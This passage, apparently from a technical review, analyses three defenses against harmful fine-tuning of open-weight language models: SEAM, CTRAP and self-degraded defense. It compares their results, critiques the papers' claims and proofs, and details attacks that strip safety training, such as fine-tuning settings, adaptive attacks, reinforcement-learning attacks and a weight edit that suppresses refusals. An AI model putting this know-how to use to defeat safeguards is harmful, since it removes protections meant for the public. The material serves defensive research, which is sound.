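The attacks made the unprotected model harmful and left its general ability almost unchanged. SEAM kept the harmfulness score low at every learning rate. At rates up to 0.00008, the protected model lost some ability but still worked, and in the sample answers from the attack at 0.00005, it refused harmful requests in fluent English. At 0.0001, its zero-shot score dropped to roughly chance level for four-option questions, and its answers were strings of short words and punctuation.

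So a model trained with SEAM simply resists the weaker attacks, and its general abilities collapse only under the stronger ones. The collapse is also abrupt. Raising the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00008 lowered the model's zero-shot score by about three points, while the next small increase lowered it by more than 13.

Wang and colleagues suspected that their classifier might react more to affirmative words such as "yes" or "sure" than to harmful content, so they also had GPT-4o judge the answers. After each of these attacks, GPT-4o rated at most 2% of the protected model's answers as harmful, compared with 44.7% to 77% of the unprotected model's.

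The paper also compares SEAM with six other defenses, including TAR and RepNoise. At the lowest learning rate, most of them kept the harmfulness score low. At 0.00008 and above, the score rose sharply under most of them while general ability stayed intact, which is what an attacker wants.

Six further attacks on Llama-2-7B used 10,000 harmful examples, some with LoRA or plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't rescale its steps the way AdamW does. None of them compromised the model by the team's definition, which requires a harmfulness score above 10% and a zero-shot score above 30%. With LoRA, the harmfulness score was 5.1% and the zero-shot score was 48.6% at a learning rate of 0.00005, and they were 6.4% and 47.7% at 0.0001. The model kept nearly all its ability, so in these cases too it resisted the attack rather than collapsing.

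Training with SEAM takes about as long as training with its closest rivals. Its training time was 135.7, compared with 126.2 for TAR and 161.9 for RepNoise. The paper gives no unit, so only the ratios are meaningful. Without the coupling loss, SEAM's time drops to 43.7, so the extra gradients roughly triple the training time.

### Which loss causes the collapse

When only the coupling loss was removed, the attacks left the model's general ability largely unaffected. When only the unlearning loss was removed, the model still deteriorated, but less than with all the losses in place. When only the refusal loss was removed, the model performed close to chance even before an attack.

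Changing the weight $\beta$ of the coupling loss is more informative. The table gives the harmfulness and zero-shot scores, in that order:

| Weight of the coupling loss | Zero-shot score before attack | After attack at 0.00005 | After attack at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50.9 | 3.3 / 48.7 | 67.5 / 47.3 |
| 0.001 | 51.3 | 3.1 / 43.1 | 0.0 / 25.1 |
| 0.01 (default) | 50.9 | 3.1 / 42.7 | 0.2 / 25.8 |
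| 0.1 | 48.4 | 4.3 / 42.6 | 1.5 / 24.2 |
| 1 | 46.1 | 3.0 / 42.3 | 0.0 / 25.5 |

With the coupling loss weighted at only 0.0001, the model resisted the weaker attack (learning rate 0.00005) just as well, but the stronger attack (learning rate 0.0001) left it both harmful and capable. Resistance to the weaker attack therefore seems to come mainly from the unlearning and refusal losses. The coupling loss matters against the stronger attack, where those two losses are not enough. Raising its weight above the default lowered general ability before the attack without improving protection.

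Varying the weight $\alpha$ of the refusal loss from 0.01 to 5 made little difference, but removing the loss wrecked the model. A small amount of refusal training therefore seems to be enough to balance the unlearning.

A later paper, *Token Buncher* (2025), provides some outside evidence that coupling works without unlearning. It combines its own defense, built for attackers who reward harmful answers instead of supplying them, with SEAM's coupling and refusal losses and leaves out the unlearning loss. The paper used a batch size of only four for the harmful fine-tuning because, with a large one, the model deteriorated too quickly to show how harmfulness and ability trade off. Larger batches may speed up the deterioration because they give a more accurate harmful gradient, which would follow the coupled direction more closely.

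### Plots of the gradients

To explain the collapse, Wang and colleagues computed gradients on 100 batches of harmful data and 100 of harmless data. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the gradients along the second and third of these directions. The main plot shows the gradients for one weight matrix in the middle of the network.

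In the unprotected model, the harmful and harmless gradients overlap, which the team sees as a partial explanation of why harmless fine-tuning can erode safety. Booster, a defense that makes a simulated harmful step less effective, moves the two groups further apart. RepNoise scatters the harmful gradients without clearly separating them from the harmless ones. With SEAM, the two groups point in opposite directions, and plots for four other parts of the network show angles of more than 90 degrees between them.

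The plots are consistent with the intended mechanism but can't establish it. They leave out the first principal component, the direction of greatest variation, because it separates the groups in every model, including the unprotected one. Two gradients can oppose each other in the plotted plane and still have a positive dot product in the full space. The cosine between the gradients is better evidence, and the team's training curves show it falling sharply during the first 250 steps and then leveling off. But those curves cover the defender's training, and the plots don't track the gradients during an attack.

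### Honest fine-tuning

To check for false alarms, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the protected and unprotected models on four ordinary tasks. They found little difference:

| Task | Unprotected | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (whether a film review is positive) | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| AG News (topics of news stories) | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 40.4 | 43.7 |

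They got similar results on exam questions in mathematics and logic, medicine, and law and politics, where the two models ended within 1.4 points of each other.

As a harder test, the team fine-tuned both models with LoRA on 2,000 legitimate prompts that look harmful because they touch on sensitive subjects. SEAM's zero-shot score rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. It wrongly refused 8% of safe prompts, down from 16%, and still refused 98% of unsafe ones. The unprotected model's refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 100% to 90%. This fits the prediction that harmless training should help preserve safety when the gradients are opposed.

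LoRA is a weak test, however, because the protected model lost only a few points even after LoRA training on purely harmful data, so harmless data were unlikely to make it collapse. In another experiment, the team trained all the weights on harmless Alpaca data, and the zero-shot score stayed at 51.5%. But that run used a learning rate of 0.00005, at which purely harmful data don't cause full collapse either, and the defender's harmless examples also came from Alpaca. For the four ordinary tasks, the paper refers to an earlier set-up and doesn't state a learning rate. A useful further test would be to train all the weights on harmless data at a rate of 0.0001 or above, where harmful training destroys the model.

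### Mixing harmful and harmless data

Most attackers and careless customers won't upload a purely harmful dataset. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed BeaverTails examples into Alpaca data and fine-tuned at 0.00005. The scores are again percentages:

| Share of harmful data | Harmfulness, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | Zero-shot, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 51.5 |
| 1% | 12.6 | 5.5 | 51.2 |
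| 5% | 27.5 | 5.5 | 52.6 |
| 10% | 50.9 | 9.1 | 50.7 |
| 20% | 76.6 | 9.5 | 50.8 |

SEAM was much less harmful than the unprotected model. But at 20% harmful data its score was just under the 10% line, and general ability did not collapse. The team says that utility degrades gracefully as the share of harmful data grows. The zero-shot scores don't support this, because the score at 20% is only 0.7 points below the score with harmless data alone.

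This may be a good outcome for a provider that sells fine-tuning, because a customer who accidentally includes some harmful examples still gets a working model that refuses most harmful requests. It is less reassuring for an open-weight release, where the attacker was supposed to end up with either a safe model or a broken one. Because the gradients are only partly opposed, the attacker can instead get a working model that complies with some harmful requests.

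Whether the defense counts as successful also depends on the paper's 10% threshold, and the paper doesn't explain why it chose that number. A score of 9.5% counts as a success, although the model scored only 3.8% before this attack.

### New kinds of harm and other models

To test whether SEAM covers harms the defender didn't train on, the team built the defense with seven of the BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the other seven. At learning rates of 0.00005 and above, the harmfulness score was 1.5% or lower, compared with at least 77.5% without protection. At 0.00002, it was 11.7%, compared with 27.1% without protection. With that score and a zero-shot score of 49.7%, the protected model is compromised by the team's own definition, though the paper describes SEAM as effective in this test. All 14 categories come from one dataset and share a format, so the experiment doesn't show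 how SEAM would handle harmful material of a very different kind.

Four newer models gave more mixed results than Llama-2-7B. The last four columns give the protected model's harmfulness and zero-shot scores, before the attack and after attacks at three learning rates:

| Model | Zero-shot score without SEAM | Before attack | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.1 | 6.9 / 59.3 | 7.9 / 51.3 | 52.5 / 25.7 | 0.0 / 25.3 |
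| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.9 | 6.2 / 63.3 | 9.6 / 50.6 | 0.1 / 22.4 | 0.0 / 22.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.8 | 6.0 / 51.0 | 7.2 / 47.2 | 17.5 / 40.4 | 0.0 / 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 6.7 / 55.2 | 12.6 / 35.5 | 16.0 / 26.6 | 0.0 / 26.0 |

Two results, Llama-3.2-3B at 0.0001 and Llama-3.1-8B at 0.00005, exceed both of the team's limits. SEAM still helped, since the unprotected versions were far more harmful after the same attacks, scoring 77.4% and 78.0%. But it protected these models less reliably than Llama-2-7B, for which the paper reports that no attack succeeded.

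The score of 52.5% for Qwen2.5-3B is probably not cause for alarm. The model was performing at about chance level, and the classifier may have reacted to individual words in broken text. This is a guess, because the paper reports a second evaluation with GPT-4o only for Llama-2-7B.

Before any attack, SEAM lowered the zero-shot scores of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.8 points each. The other three models lost more, up to 6.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. SEAM also reduced the harmfulness scores of the four newer models, which started between 26.4% and 37.9%, to about 6% or 7%.

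### Attacks designed around the coupling

Wang and colleagues also changed the attack on Llama-2-7B in ways that might avoid or weaken the collapse. The table gives the highest harmfulness score from each group of runs:

| Change to the attack | Highest harmfulness score | Zero-shot score in that run |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless data added to the attacker's loss | 9.4 | 44.6 |
| Random noise added to the gradients | 5.7 | 42.9 |
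| A term that works against the coupling | 8.2 | 35.5 |
| Some layers left unchanged | 6.7 | 42.5 |
| Lower learning rates with many more steps | 9.9 | 39.2 |
| LoRA applied to more parts of the model | 8.6 | 45.3 |

None of these runs crossed the 10% line, though two came close and left the model with much of its ability. SOPHON's protection failed when the attacker kept training, but these results suggest that longer training alone is more likely to destroy a SEAM model than to remove its protection. Three of the six long attacks on SEAM ended in full collapse, with a harmfulness score of zero and a zero-shot score of about 25%.

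The team names three limits of its work. SEAM needs a harmless dataset, and the best choice is unknown. The choice may not be critical, since the model still collapsed at high learning rates when MathQA, a set of math problems, replaced Alpaca. The adaptive attacks tested don't cover everything an attacker might try, especially methods that pursue one harmful task while protecting the model's other abilities. The largest model tested had eight billion weights, so nobody knows whether SEAM works on very large ones.

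### Repairing a collapsed model or editing its weights

The researchers then tried to repair a collapsed Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned it for 50 epochs on 10,000 examples, using harmless data, harmful data or an equal mixture of the two. Its zero-shot score had fallen to 24.5%, and the best attempt raised it to 25.8%, compared with 51.6% for the original model. The harmfulness score stayed at 0.1% or below.

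Wang and colleagues say this repair took 50 times the resources of the attack. But it processed about 500 times as many examples, since the attack used 1,000 examples once. They conclude that a full repair might take as many resources as training from scratch, but the experiment shows only that one recipe failed. The difficulty of repair matters less for open-weight models, because an attacker who has kept a copy of the released weights can discard the collapsed model and start again.

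SEAM gave almost no protection against an attack that edits the weights directly to suppress refusals. The attack succeeded on 98% of prompts with SEAM and 99% without it. It involves no fine-tuning, so SEAM's gradient coupling has no harmful gradient step to act on. Further training on 500 refusals with more varied explanations reduced the success rate to 36%.

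## CTRAP, which trains a model to repeat one word after a harmful update

CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", aims for general collapse like SEAM, but it also trains the collapsed model to answer every prompt by repeating the word "error". Yi and colleagues, most of them at Nankai University in China, released the method in May 2025. A later version appeared at the 2026 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

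### Why removing selected knowledge fails

Yi and colleagues developed CTRAP in response to unlearning defenses, which try to remove harmful knowledge and leave the rest of the model alone. They object that unlearning deliberately preserves the model's general adaptability, so the model can still learn what kind of answer an attacker wants, even without the removed knowledge.

The evidence is the test on Llama-2-7B in which two unlearning defenses, negative preference optimization (NPO) and RepNoise, lost their advantage after about 400 steps. Both defenses raised the loss at the start of the attack, on the attacker's examples and on unseen harmful examples, but the loss then fell as quickly as it did without a defense.

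This is good evidence that the two defenses only delay an attack, but it doesn't establish why. The curves could look the same if unlearning had merely hidden the knowledge and fine-tuning uncovered it. To test this, a researcher could leave one topic out of the attacker's data and check whether the model's knowledge of it returns anyway. Yi and colleagues took their attack data and test prompts from the same collection.

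The argument also depends on the type of harm. One of the paper's sample questions is about the best place to drive over the speed limit. Any model that has learned what a highway is can answer this once it stops refusing, so there is hardly any special knowledge to remove. But a model that has really lost expert knowledge can't reconstruct it from general ability and a few hundred examples.

### A loss for saying "error"

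The collapse loss measures how far a model is from repeating the fixed word:

$$L_{\text{collapse}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta\big(e\mid x,\,y_{<t}\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from ordinary dialogue, $y$ is its answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$, and $e$ is the fixed token. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, except that the correct next token is always "error". If the model gives that token a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8. At one half it is 0.69, and it approaches zero as the probability approaches 1.

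Yi and colleagues expect a model that minimizes this loss to lose all its language ability. The model can predict the same token everywhere without using the context, so the loss no longer favors keeping the parts of the model that process it.

### How the trap works

A model that had already collapsed would be worthless, so CTRAP measures the collapse loss at the weights the model would have after a harmful update:

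$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big)$$

The alignment loss $L_{\text{align}}$ is the cross-entropy on 5,000 harmful prompts with safe answers and 5,000 helpful dialogues from the UltraChat dataset. The dialogues keep the model from learning to refuse everything. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the cross-entropy on 5,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. The size of the simulated update, $\alpha$, and the weight of the trap, $\lambda$, both default to 0.1.

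In each training step, the defender does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the harmful loss at the current weights.
2. Take one simulated step against that gradient, as an attacker would.
3. Compute the collapse loss on UltraChat dialogues at the resulting weights, along with its gradient.
4. Return to the current weights and update them to lower the alignment loss and the simulated collapse loss together.

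For a small simulated step, the collapse loss after the update is approximately

$$L_{\text{collapse}}(\theta)-\alpha\;g_{\text{harm}}\cdot g_{\text{collapse}}$$

where each $g$ is a gradient at the current weights. The defender could lower the first term by making the model say "error" straight away, but the alignment loss prevents this because it uses the same UltraChat dialogues with their real answers. That leaves the second term. Training has to make the two gradients point in similar directions, so that a step toward harmful answers is also a step toward "error". SEAM couples gradients too, but it sets the harmful gradient against the gradient of ordinary ability and has no particular output in mind.

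The paper reports three gradient computations per training step. One each for the alignment, harmful and collapse losses makes three, so CTRAP apparently omits the extra calculation that differentiating through the simulated step requires. This shortcut loses less here than it would in SEAM. With $H$ for the Hessian of each loss, the full gradient of the trap term is approximately

$$g_{\text{collapse}}-\alpha\,H_{\text{collapse}}\,g_{\text{harm}}-\alpha\,H_{\text{harm}}\,g_{\text{collapse}}$$

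The last two terms align the gradients. The collapse gradient at the simulated weights already includes the middle term, so the shortcut drops only the last one.

### One word or equal probabilities

SOPHON's KLU loss for classifiers and TAR's entropy reward push a model toward equal probabilities for all its options, while CTRAP puts nearly all the probability on one option. Both targets give the defender a loss with a lower bound, which avoids the instability of maximizing cross-entropy. If a model reaches either target, its output no longer depends on its input.

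They differ in what a model can retain while coming close to the target. Probabilities are exactly equal only when the model no longer ranks any token above another. But a model can bring the collapse loss as close to zero as the defender likes and keep its whole ranking of the other tokens. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits shows why:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{collapse}}}{\partial z_e}=p_e-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{collapse}}}{\partial z_i}=p_i\quad(i\neq e)$$

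Once $p_e$ is close to 1, every entry is close to zero, regardless of how the other tokens are ranked. Suppose a working model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 as the next word after "The capital of France is". A collapsed model might give "error" 0.99 and "Paris" 0.009. If the person running the model forbids the token "error" and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, "Paris" is back at 0.9.

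This means that repeating "error" is weak evidence of the deep collapse that Yi and colleagues describe, although training may still damage the model's abilities much more than the loss requires. They don't report what their collapsed models produce when "error" is unavailable. One of their sample answers, to a question about the ingredients of LSD, starts with "LSD, or lysergic acid" before the repetition begins, so at least some relevant knowledge survived.

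### One simulated step or many

SOPHON simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning and scores the result after each one, and TAR simulates 64 steps. CTRAP simulates only one, which takes far less compute, and this matters for models with seven to nine billion weights. But a real attack in the paper's main test lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the one simulated step has to represent them all.

Zloczower and colleagues place CTRAP in the same family as MLAC, TAR and Booster because all four methods evaluate a model by its state after a simulated attack. The methods differ in which state the defender wants. Booster, like CTRAP, simulates a single step, but it trains the model to learn as little harm as possible from that step.

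A single step also can't capture a conflict that arises later in the attack. The trap has to keep producing collapse while the attacker's examples, which contain normal sentences, train the model to write fluently. On a harmful answer, the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the logit for "error" is $p_e$, the probability the model currently gives that token. So the more strongly the model predicts "error", the harder the next step pushes that logit down.

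CTRAP's loss does not reward the model for staying collapsed. Scoring the model at many steps of a simulated attack would give little reward for a collapse that the attacker soon reverses. But even 50 steps do not guarantee a lasting collapse, as SOPHON's failure against Adam shows.

### Attacks with purely harmful data

The May 2025 paper tests CTRAP on Google's Gemma2-9B, Meta's Llama2-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. The attackers fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 100 to 500 harmful examples from BeaverTails. They made 20 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of ten, so each attack took 200 to 1,000 steps.

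The harmfulness score is the percentage of 1,000 test questions for which a moderation model flags the question and answer together as harmful. (For SEAM, it was the average of a classifier's scores.)

| Harmful examples | Gemma2-9B, no defense | Gemma2-9B, CTRAP | Llama2-7B, no defense | Llama2-7B, CTRAP | Qwen2-7B, no defense | Qwen2-7B, CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
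| 200 | 22.6 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 43.8 | 2.5 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
| 400 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 44.0 | 12.8 | 30.6 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 65.5 | 11.3 | 52.6 | 30.7 | 36.7 | 1.6 |

CTRAP did much better than the alternatives in the larger attacks. With 500 examples on Gemma2-9B, the other four defenses (NPO, RepNoise, Booster and Vaccine) had harmfulness scores between 58.0 and 66.9, about the same as the undefended model. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that later disturbances do less damage. NPO had lower harmfulness scores than CTRAP in the smallest attacks on Gemma2-9B and Llama2-7B, although Yi and colleagues claim that CTRAP wins in every setting.

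According to the paper, the collapse deepens as harmful fine-tuning continues, so longer attacks should leave the model more broken but no more harmful. The table shows this pattern for Qwen2-7B, but Llama2-7B's harmfulness score rose from 2.7 to 30.7 between 300 and 500 examples, and Gemma2-9B's score rose by a smaller amount.

The moderation model sometimes counts an answer as safe only if it explicitly refuses, so it could rate nonsense as harmful. Yi and colleagues therefore also scored the answers without the questions, and the harmfulness of the protected Llama2-7B still rose from 1.0% to 23.0% over the same range. A model that only repeated "error" would have stayed near zero, so the scoring can't explain the increase. The attack was clearly starting to overcome the trap, but the experiment doesn't show whether the extra examples or the extra steps were responsible, because both increased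 together.

### Attacks with mixed data

Yi and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into SST-2, the film review task, in five proportions from 5% to 25%. The paper's fine-tuning datasets have 500 examples by default, so 25% would mean 125 harmful ones.

| Model | Average, no defense | Average, CTRAP | 25% harmful, no defense | 25% harmful, CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 16.2 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 3.3 |
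| Llama2-7B | 22.7 | 3.6 | 30.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.4 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 0.9 |

The results were closer here. Booster averaged 2.7 on Qwen2-7B and 3.1 on Llama2-7B, where it did slightly better than CTRAP. But when the data were purely harmful, Booster averaged 29.7 on Llama2-7B, compared with CTRAP's 10.4.

The May 2025 paper contains two mistakes in the scores it reports for other defenses. In the results for mixed data on Gemma2-9B, the rows for Vaccine and NPO have the same twelve values. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the true scores of at least one of them are unknown. A summary table also swaps the averages of Booster and RepNoise for purely harmful data on all three models. Its individual scores match the detailed tables, which list the averages correctly. Correcting the swap lowers Booster's overall average from 17.5 to 16.9 and reduces CTRAP's lead over it from 13.5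 to 12.9 points. Neither mistake affects CTRAP's own scores.

### Did the models collapse?

Yi and colleagues treat the low scores for answers alone as strong evidence of collapse, but refusals would also produce low scores. Unlike SEAM's developers, they don't include general benchmark results from after an attack in their May 2025 paper.

The CTRAP paper presents sample answers and loss curves as evidence of collapse. In the samples, the protected model begins its answers after harmful fine-tuning with a few ordinary words and then repeats "error" until it reaches the length limit, while models with other defenses answer the questions. The paper prints too few samples to show how often this happens.

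The loss curves are hard to interpret because the paper's text contradicts its formula for the collapse loss. Under the formula, the loss should start high in a healthy model and fall as the model collapses, and the training objective minimizes it. But according to the text, the loss rises sharply under harmful fine-tuning, a sign that the trap has been activated, and stays low under harmless fine-tuning. An appendix also describes CTRAP as aiming for a high collapse loss after the simulated step.

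The sample answers suggest that the formula is right and the description is wrong. Training for a high collapse loss would teach the model to avoid the word "error", but the attacked models write it almost constantly. The curves may show a different quantity, such as the ordinary loss on dialogue, which would rise as a model broke down. Until that is clear, the curves are poor evidence for when the trap activates.

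For mixed data, the paper also doesn't report how well the attacked models classified film reviews. A customer who accidentally included some harmful examples might get a safe and useful classifier or one that could only write "error", and the harmfulness scores would be low in both cases.

### Harmless fine-tuning

Legitimate customers did about as well with CTRAP as without it. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 500 harmless examples of each of three tasks and measured accuracy in percent:

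| Model | SST-2, no defense | SST-2, CTRAP | AG News, no defense | AG News, CTRAP | GSM8K, no defense | GSM8K, CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 92.7 | 92.3 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 92.4 | 94.5 | 84.2 | 82.4 | 60.5 | 57.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 94.0 | 94.2 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 50.7 | 53.8 |

On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the average score over the three models is 40.7% both with and without CTRAP. With CTRAP, the score was 3.0 points lower on Qwen2-7B and 3.1 points higher on Gemma2-9B. Differences of this size may be due to chance, since the test had 1,000 questions and the paper reports no repeated runs. NPO and Booster had higher averages, at 44.5% and 43.7%.

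Film reviews, news topics and school mathematics have little in common with harmful requests, so they are unlikely to set off the trap by mistake. A medical or legal dataset with sensitive but legitimate questions would be a harder test. Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on SEAM, but the May 2025 paper does not include one for CTRAP.

### Sensitivity to the settings

CTRAP's protection depends heavily on $\lambda$ and $\alpha$. Yi and colleagues varied each while keeping the other at 0.1, and attacked the model with 100 harmful examples. They don't name the model, but the results at the default settings match those for Llama2-7B, whose harmfulness score without a defense was 13.0.

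| Value of the setting | Harmfulness score when varying $\lambda$ | Harmfulness score when varying $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 12.2 | 10.5 |

The default is the best value in both columns by a wide margin. Halving $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.05 nearly quadrupled the score, and at 0.01 the trap gave almost no protection. Accuracy on film reviews stayed between 91.3% and 92.9% throughout, so a defender who tested only harmless tasks would not notice that the trap had failed.

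Yi and colleagues suggest that a very small or very large simulated step doesn't resemble a real attack. That is plausible, but it implies that the right $\alpha$ depends on the attack, so an attacker could weaken the trap by using a learning rate and number of steps that don't suit the defender's $\alpha$. They also suggest that a low $\lambda$ makes the trap ineffective, while a high $\lambda$ interferes with safety training. However, the score is slightly better at $\lambda = 0.01$ than at 0.05, so part of the pattern may be noise. These attacks were also the smallest in the paper, and they don't repeat the comparison with 500 examples, where the default settings held up much less well on this model.

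Building in the trap takes about 2.8 times as long as ordinary safety training and requires an extra 6.72 GB of graphics memory. The provider does this once and can then fine-tune the protected model for any number of customers without repeating it.

### Stronger and different attacks

The attacks in the paper are mild. They all use LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00001, and the purely harmful datasets contain at most 500 examples. The defender's training uses a rate of 0.0005, fifty times as high. Even without a defense, 100 harmful examples raised the harmfulness score of Gemma2-9B to only 7.1. SEAM's tests used learning rates up to twenty times the rate of these attacks, and some of SEAM's attacks trained all the weights.

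These tests suit the service setting but provide little evidence about what would happen if someone downloaded the weights. The attackers also drew their examples from the same distribution as the defender's, so the tests don't show how the trap would respond to an unfamiliar kind of harm.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue in *Antibody* that defenses providers build in before fine-tuning may not withstand many training steps or a large learning rate, because they are fixed in advance. Their method therefore adds a second stage, in which the provider gives less weight to examples that look harmful while training the customer's model. A provider could also do this in CTRAP's service setting, but not after an open-weight release.

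Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP and five other defenses on four models and found that longer training eroded the protection. In every run, the protected model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release.

CTRAP also works less well when the attacker uses reinforcement learning. CTRAP's simulated attacker trains the model to imitate harmful answers. In reinforcement learning, the attacker needs only harmful questions and a program that scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting updates can therefore differ from the simulated one. *Token Buncher*, which presents a defense against reinforcement learning attacks, reports that CTRAP reduced the harmfulness score by only 10.1% under these attacks.

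## Self-degraded defense, which trains on mismatched answers

In self-degraded defense (SDD), Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a language model to respond to harmful prompts with good answers to unrelated questions. They expect that an attacker who trains this behavior away will also damage the model's ability to give good answers to anything, causing general collapse. Unlike the losses in SEAM and CTRAP, the SDD loss has no term for what a harmful update should do to the model.

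### Building the mismatched pairs

The training set contains 8,000 pairs, which the defender builds in three steps:

1. Take harmful prompts from BeaverTails, with the same number from each category of harm.
2. For each prompt, draw a random answer from Alpaca or from LIMA, a similar collection, and ignore the instruction it originally belonged to.
3. Compare the prompt and the answer with SentenceBERT, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are. If the cosine similarity is above a threshold, draw another answer.

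The third step is there because a random answer about chemistry might help someone who asked about explosives. The paper doesn't state the threshold.

An invented example pairs the prompt "How can I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing?" with the answer "Rinse the rice until the water runs clear, then simmer it for 15 minutes with the lid on."

The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the mismatched answer:

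$$L_{\text{SDD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\big(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the harmful prompt, $y$ is the unrelated answer, and $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$. Training takes 500 steps with a batch size of 24, so the model sees each pair one and a half times on average. The learning rate is 0.0000005, one fortieth of SEAM's.

The data include no harmless prompts, so the loss doesn't reward good performance on ordinary tasks. The low learning rate probably helps preserve that performance, because it keeps the weights close to their original values.

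### Why harmful training should damage good answers

Let $y_o$ be the released model's answer to a harmful prompt $x$, and $y_c$ the harmful answer in the attacker's data. Chen and colleagues describe the attack as maximizing the probability that $y_c$ beats $y_o$. They calculate this probability with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning two scores into a preference:

$$P=\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_o)}}$$

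They conclude that the attack makes $y_o$ less probable. In a model with ordinary safety training, $y_o$ is a refusal. In a model trained with SDD, it is a good answer to another question, and they argue that making good answers less probable lowers the model's general ability.

The attack does make $y_o$ less probable as a response to $x$, but the paper's derivation doesn't show this. It uses the score

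$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_*(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_*$ is the model the attacker wants. Suppose that $\pi_*$ gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.8 and the original answer 0.1. If the released model has these two values the other way round, $P$ is 0.98. Once the attack has fully succeeded, the model matches $\pi_*$ and $P$ is 0.5. Maximizing $P$ would therefore favor the original answer, the reverse of what the attacker wants. The conclusion has a simpler justification. The probabilities of all possible answers to $x$ add up to 1, so raising the harmful answer's probability leaves less for the others.

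The larger problem is that the argument doesn't show that the attack's effect on one prompt would spread to others. A rice recipe is a bad answer to a question about a flatmate's messages, and an ordinary model would give it almost no probability there. An attack that makes the recipe improbable in that context corrects a mistake that the defender trained into the model. For general collapse, the attack would also have to make the recipe less probable after a question about cooking rice. That could happen, since the model uses the same weights for both prompts, but it isn't automatic. In SEAM's tests, harmful fine-tuning removed the refusals of the unprotected Llama-2-7B and left its general ability almost unchanged.

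The attacker's loss also acts on the mismatched answer only at the first few tokens, where a recipe, for example, still competes with the harmful answer. The model trains by predicting each token from the harmful answer's earlier tokens, so after the first few it is continuing a text that is plainly not a recipe.

Even by Chen and colleagues' account, the protection is incomplete. They accept that the attacked model will tend to give harmful answers to the prompts in the attacker's data, and expect it to produce nonsense only for harmful prompts it hasn't seen.

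### What the theorem assumes and proves

The paper also has a theorem about whether harmful fine-tuning can lower general ability at all. It relies on a much simplified picture of a language model, taken from earlier work on averaging the weights of two models:

- The model is a linear classifier that either uses or ignores each of a fixed set of features.
- Reliable features always point to the correct class. Unreliable ones do so with probability $1-p$ and otherwise point to a class at random.
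- The features are independent directions (orthogonal vectors), and there is little noise.
- The attacked model is a weighted average of the released model, with weight $\lambda$, and a model that is almost perfect for the attacker's task, with weight $1-\lambda$.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept for a real network. It implies that an attacker who continued in a straight line from the released weights past the fine-tuned ones would reach a nearly perfect model.

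Suppose that the released model uses $v$ reliable and $s$ unreliable features, and the attacker's ideal model uses $v_*$ and $s_*$. If the two have no features in common, the formulas for general accuracy before and after the attack are

$$F\!\left(\frac{(1-p)s+v}{\sqrt{s}}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad F\!\left(\frac{(1-p)(s+s_*)+v+v_*}{\sqrt{s+s_*}}\right)$$

where $F$ is an increasing function. The theorem states that accuracy falls in some cases where $v_*$ is smaller than $v$ and $s_*$ is larger than $s$.

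The proof ends with an inequality that can't be true. It replaces $v_*$ with the larger $v$ and then requires the second numerator to be smaller than the first, although the second equals the first plus nonnegative terms. But the second fraction can be smaller because its denominator is larger. For example, with $p=0.9$, $v=3$, $s=4$, $v_*=1$ and $s_*=21$, the value inside $F$ falls from 1.7 to 1.3.

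The formulas don't support all of the paper's conclusions. Chen and colleagues say that accuracy is likely to fall when $s_*$ is large, but if $s_*$ is 300 in the same example, the value rises to 1.97. They also present the second formula as an upper limit for every $\lambda$, but when $\lambda$ is close to 1, the attack has barely changed the model, so the true value must be close to 1.7, above the supposed limit of 1.3.

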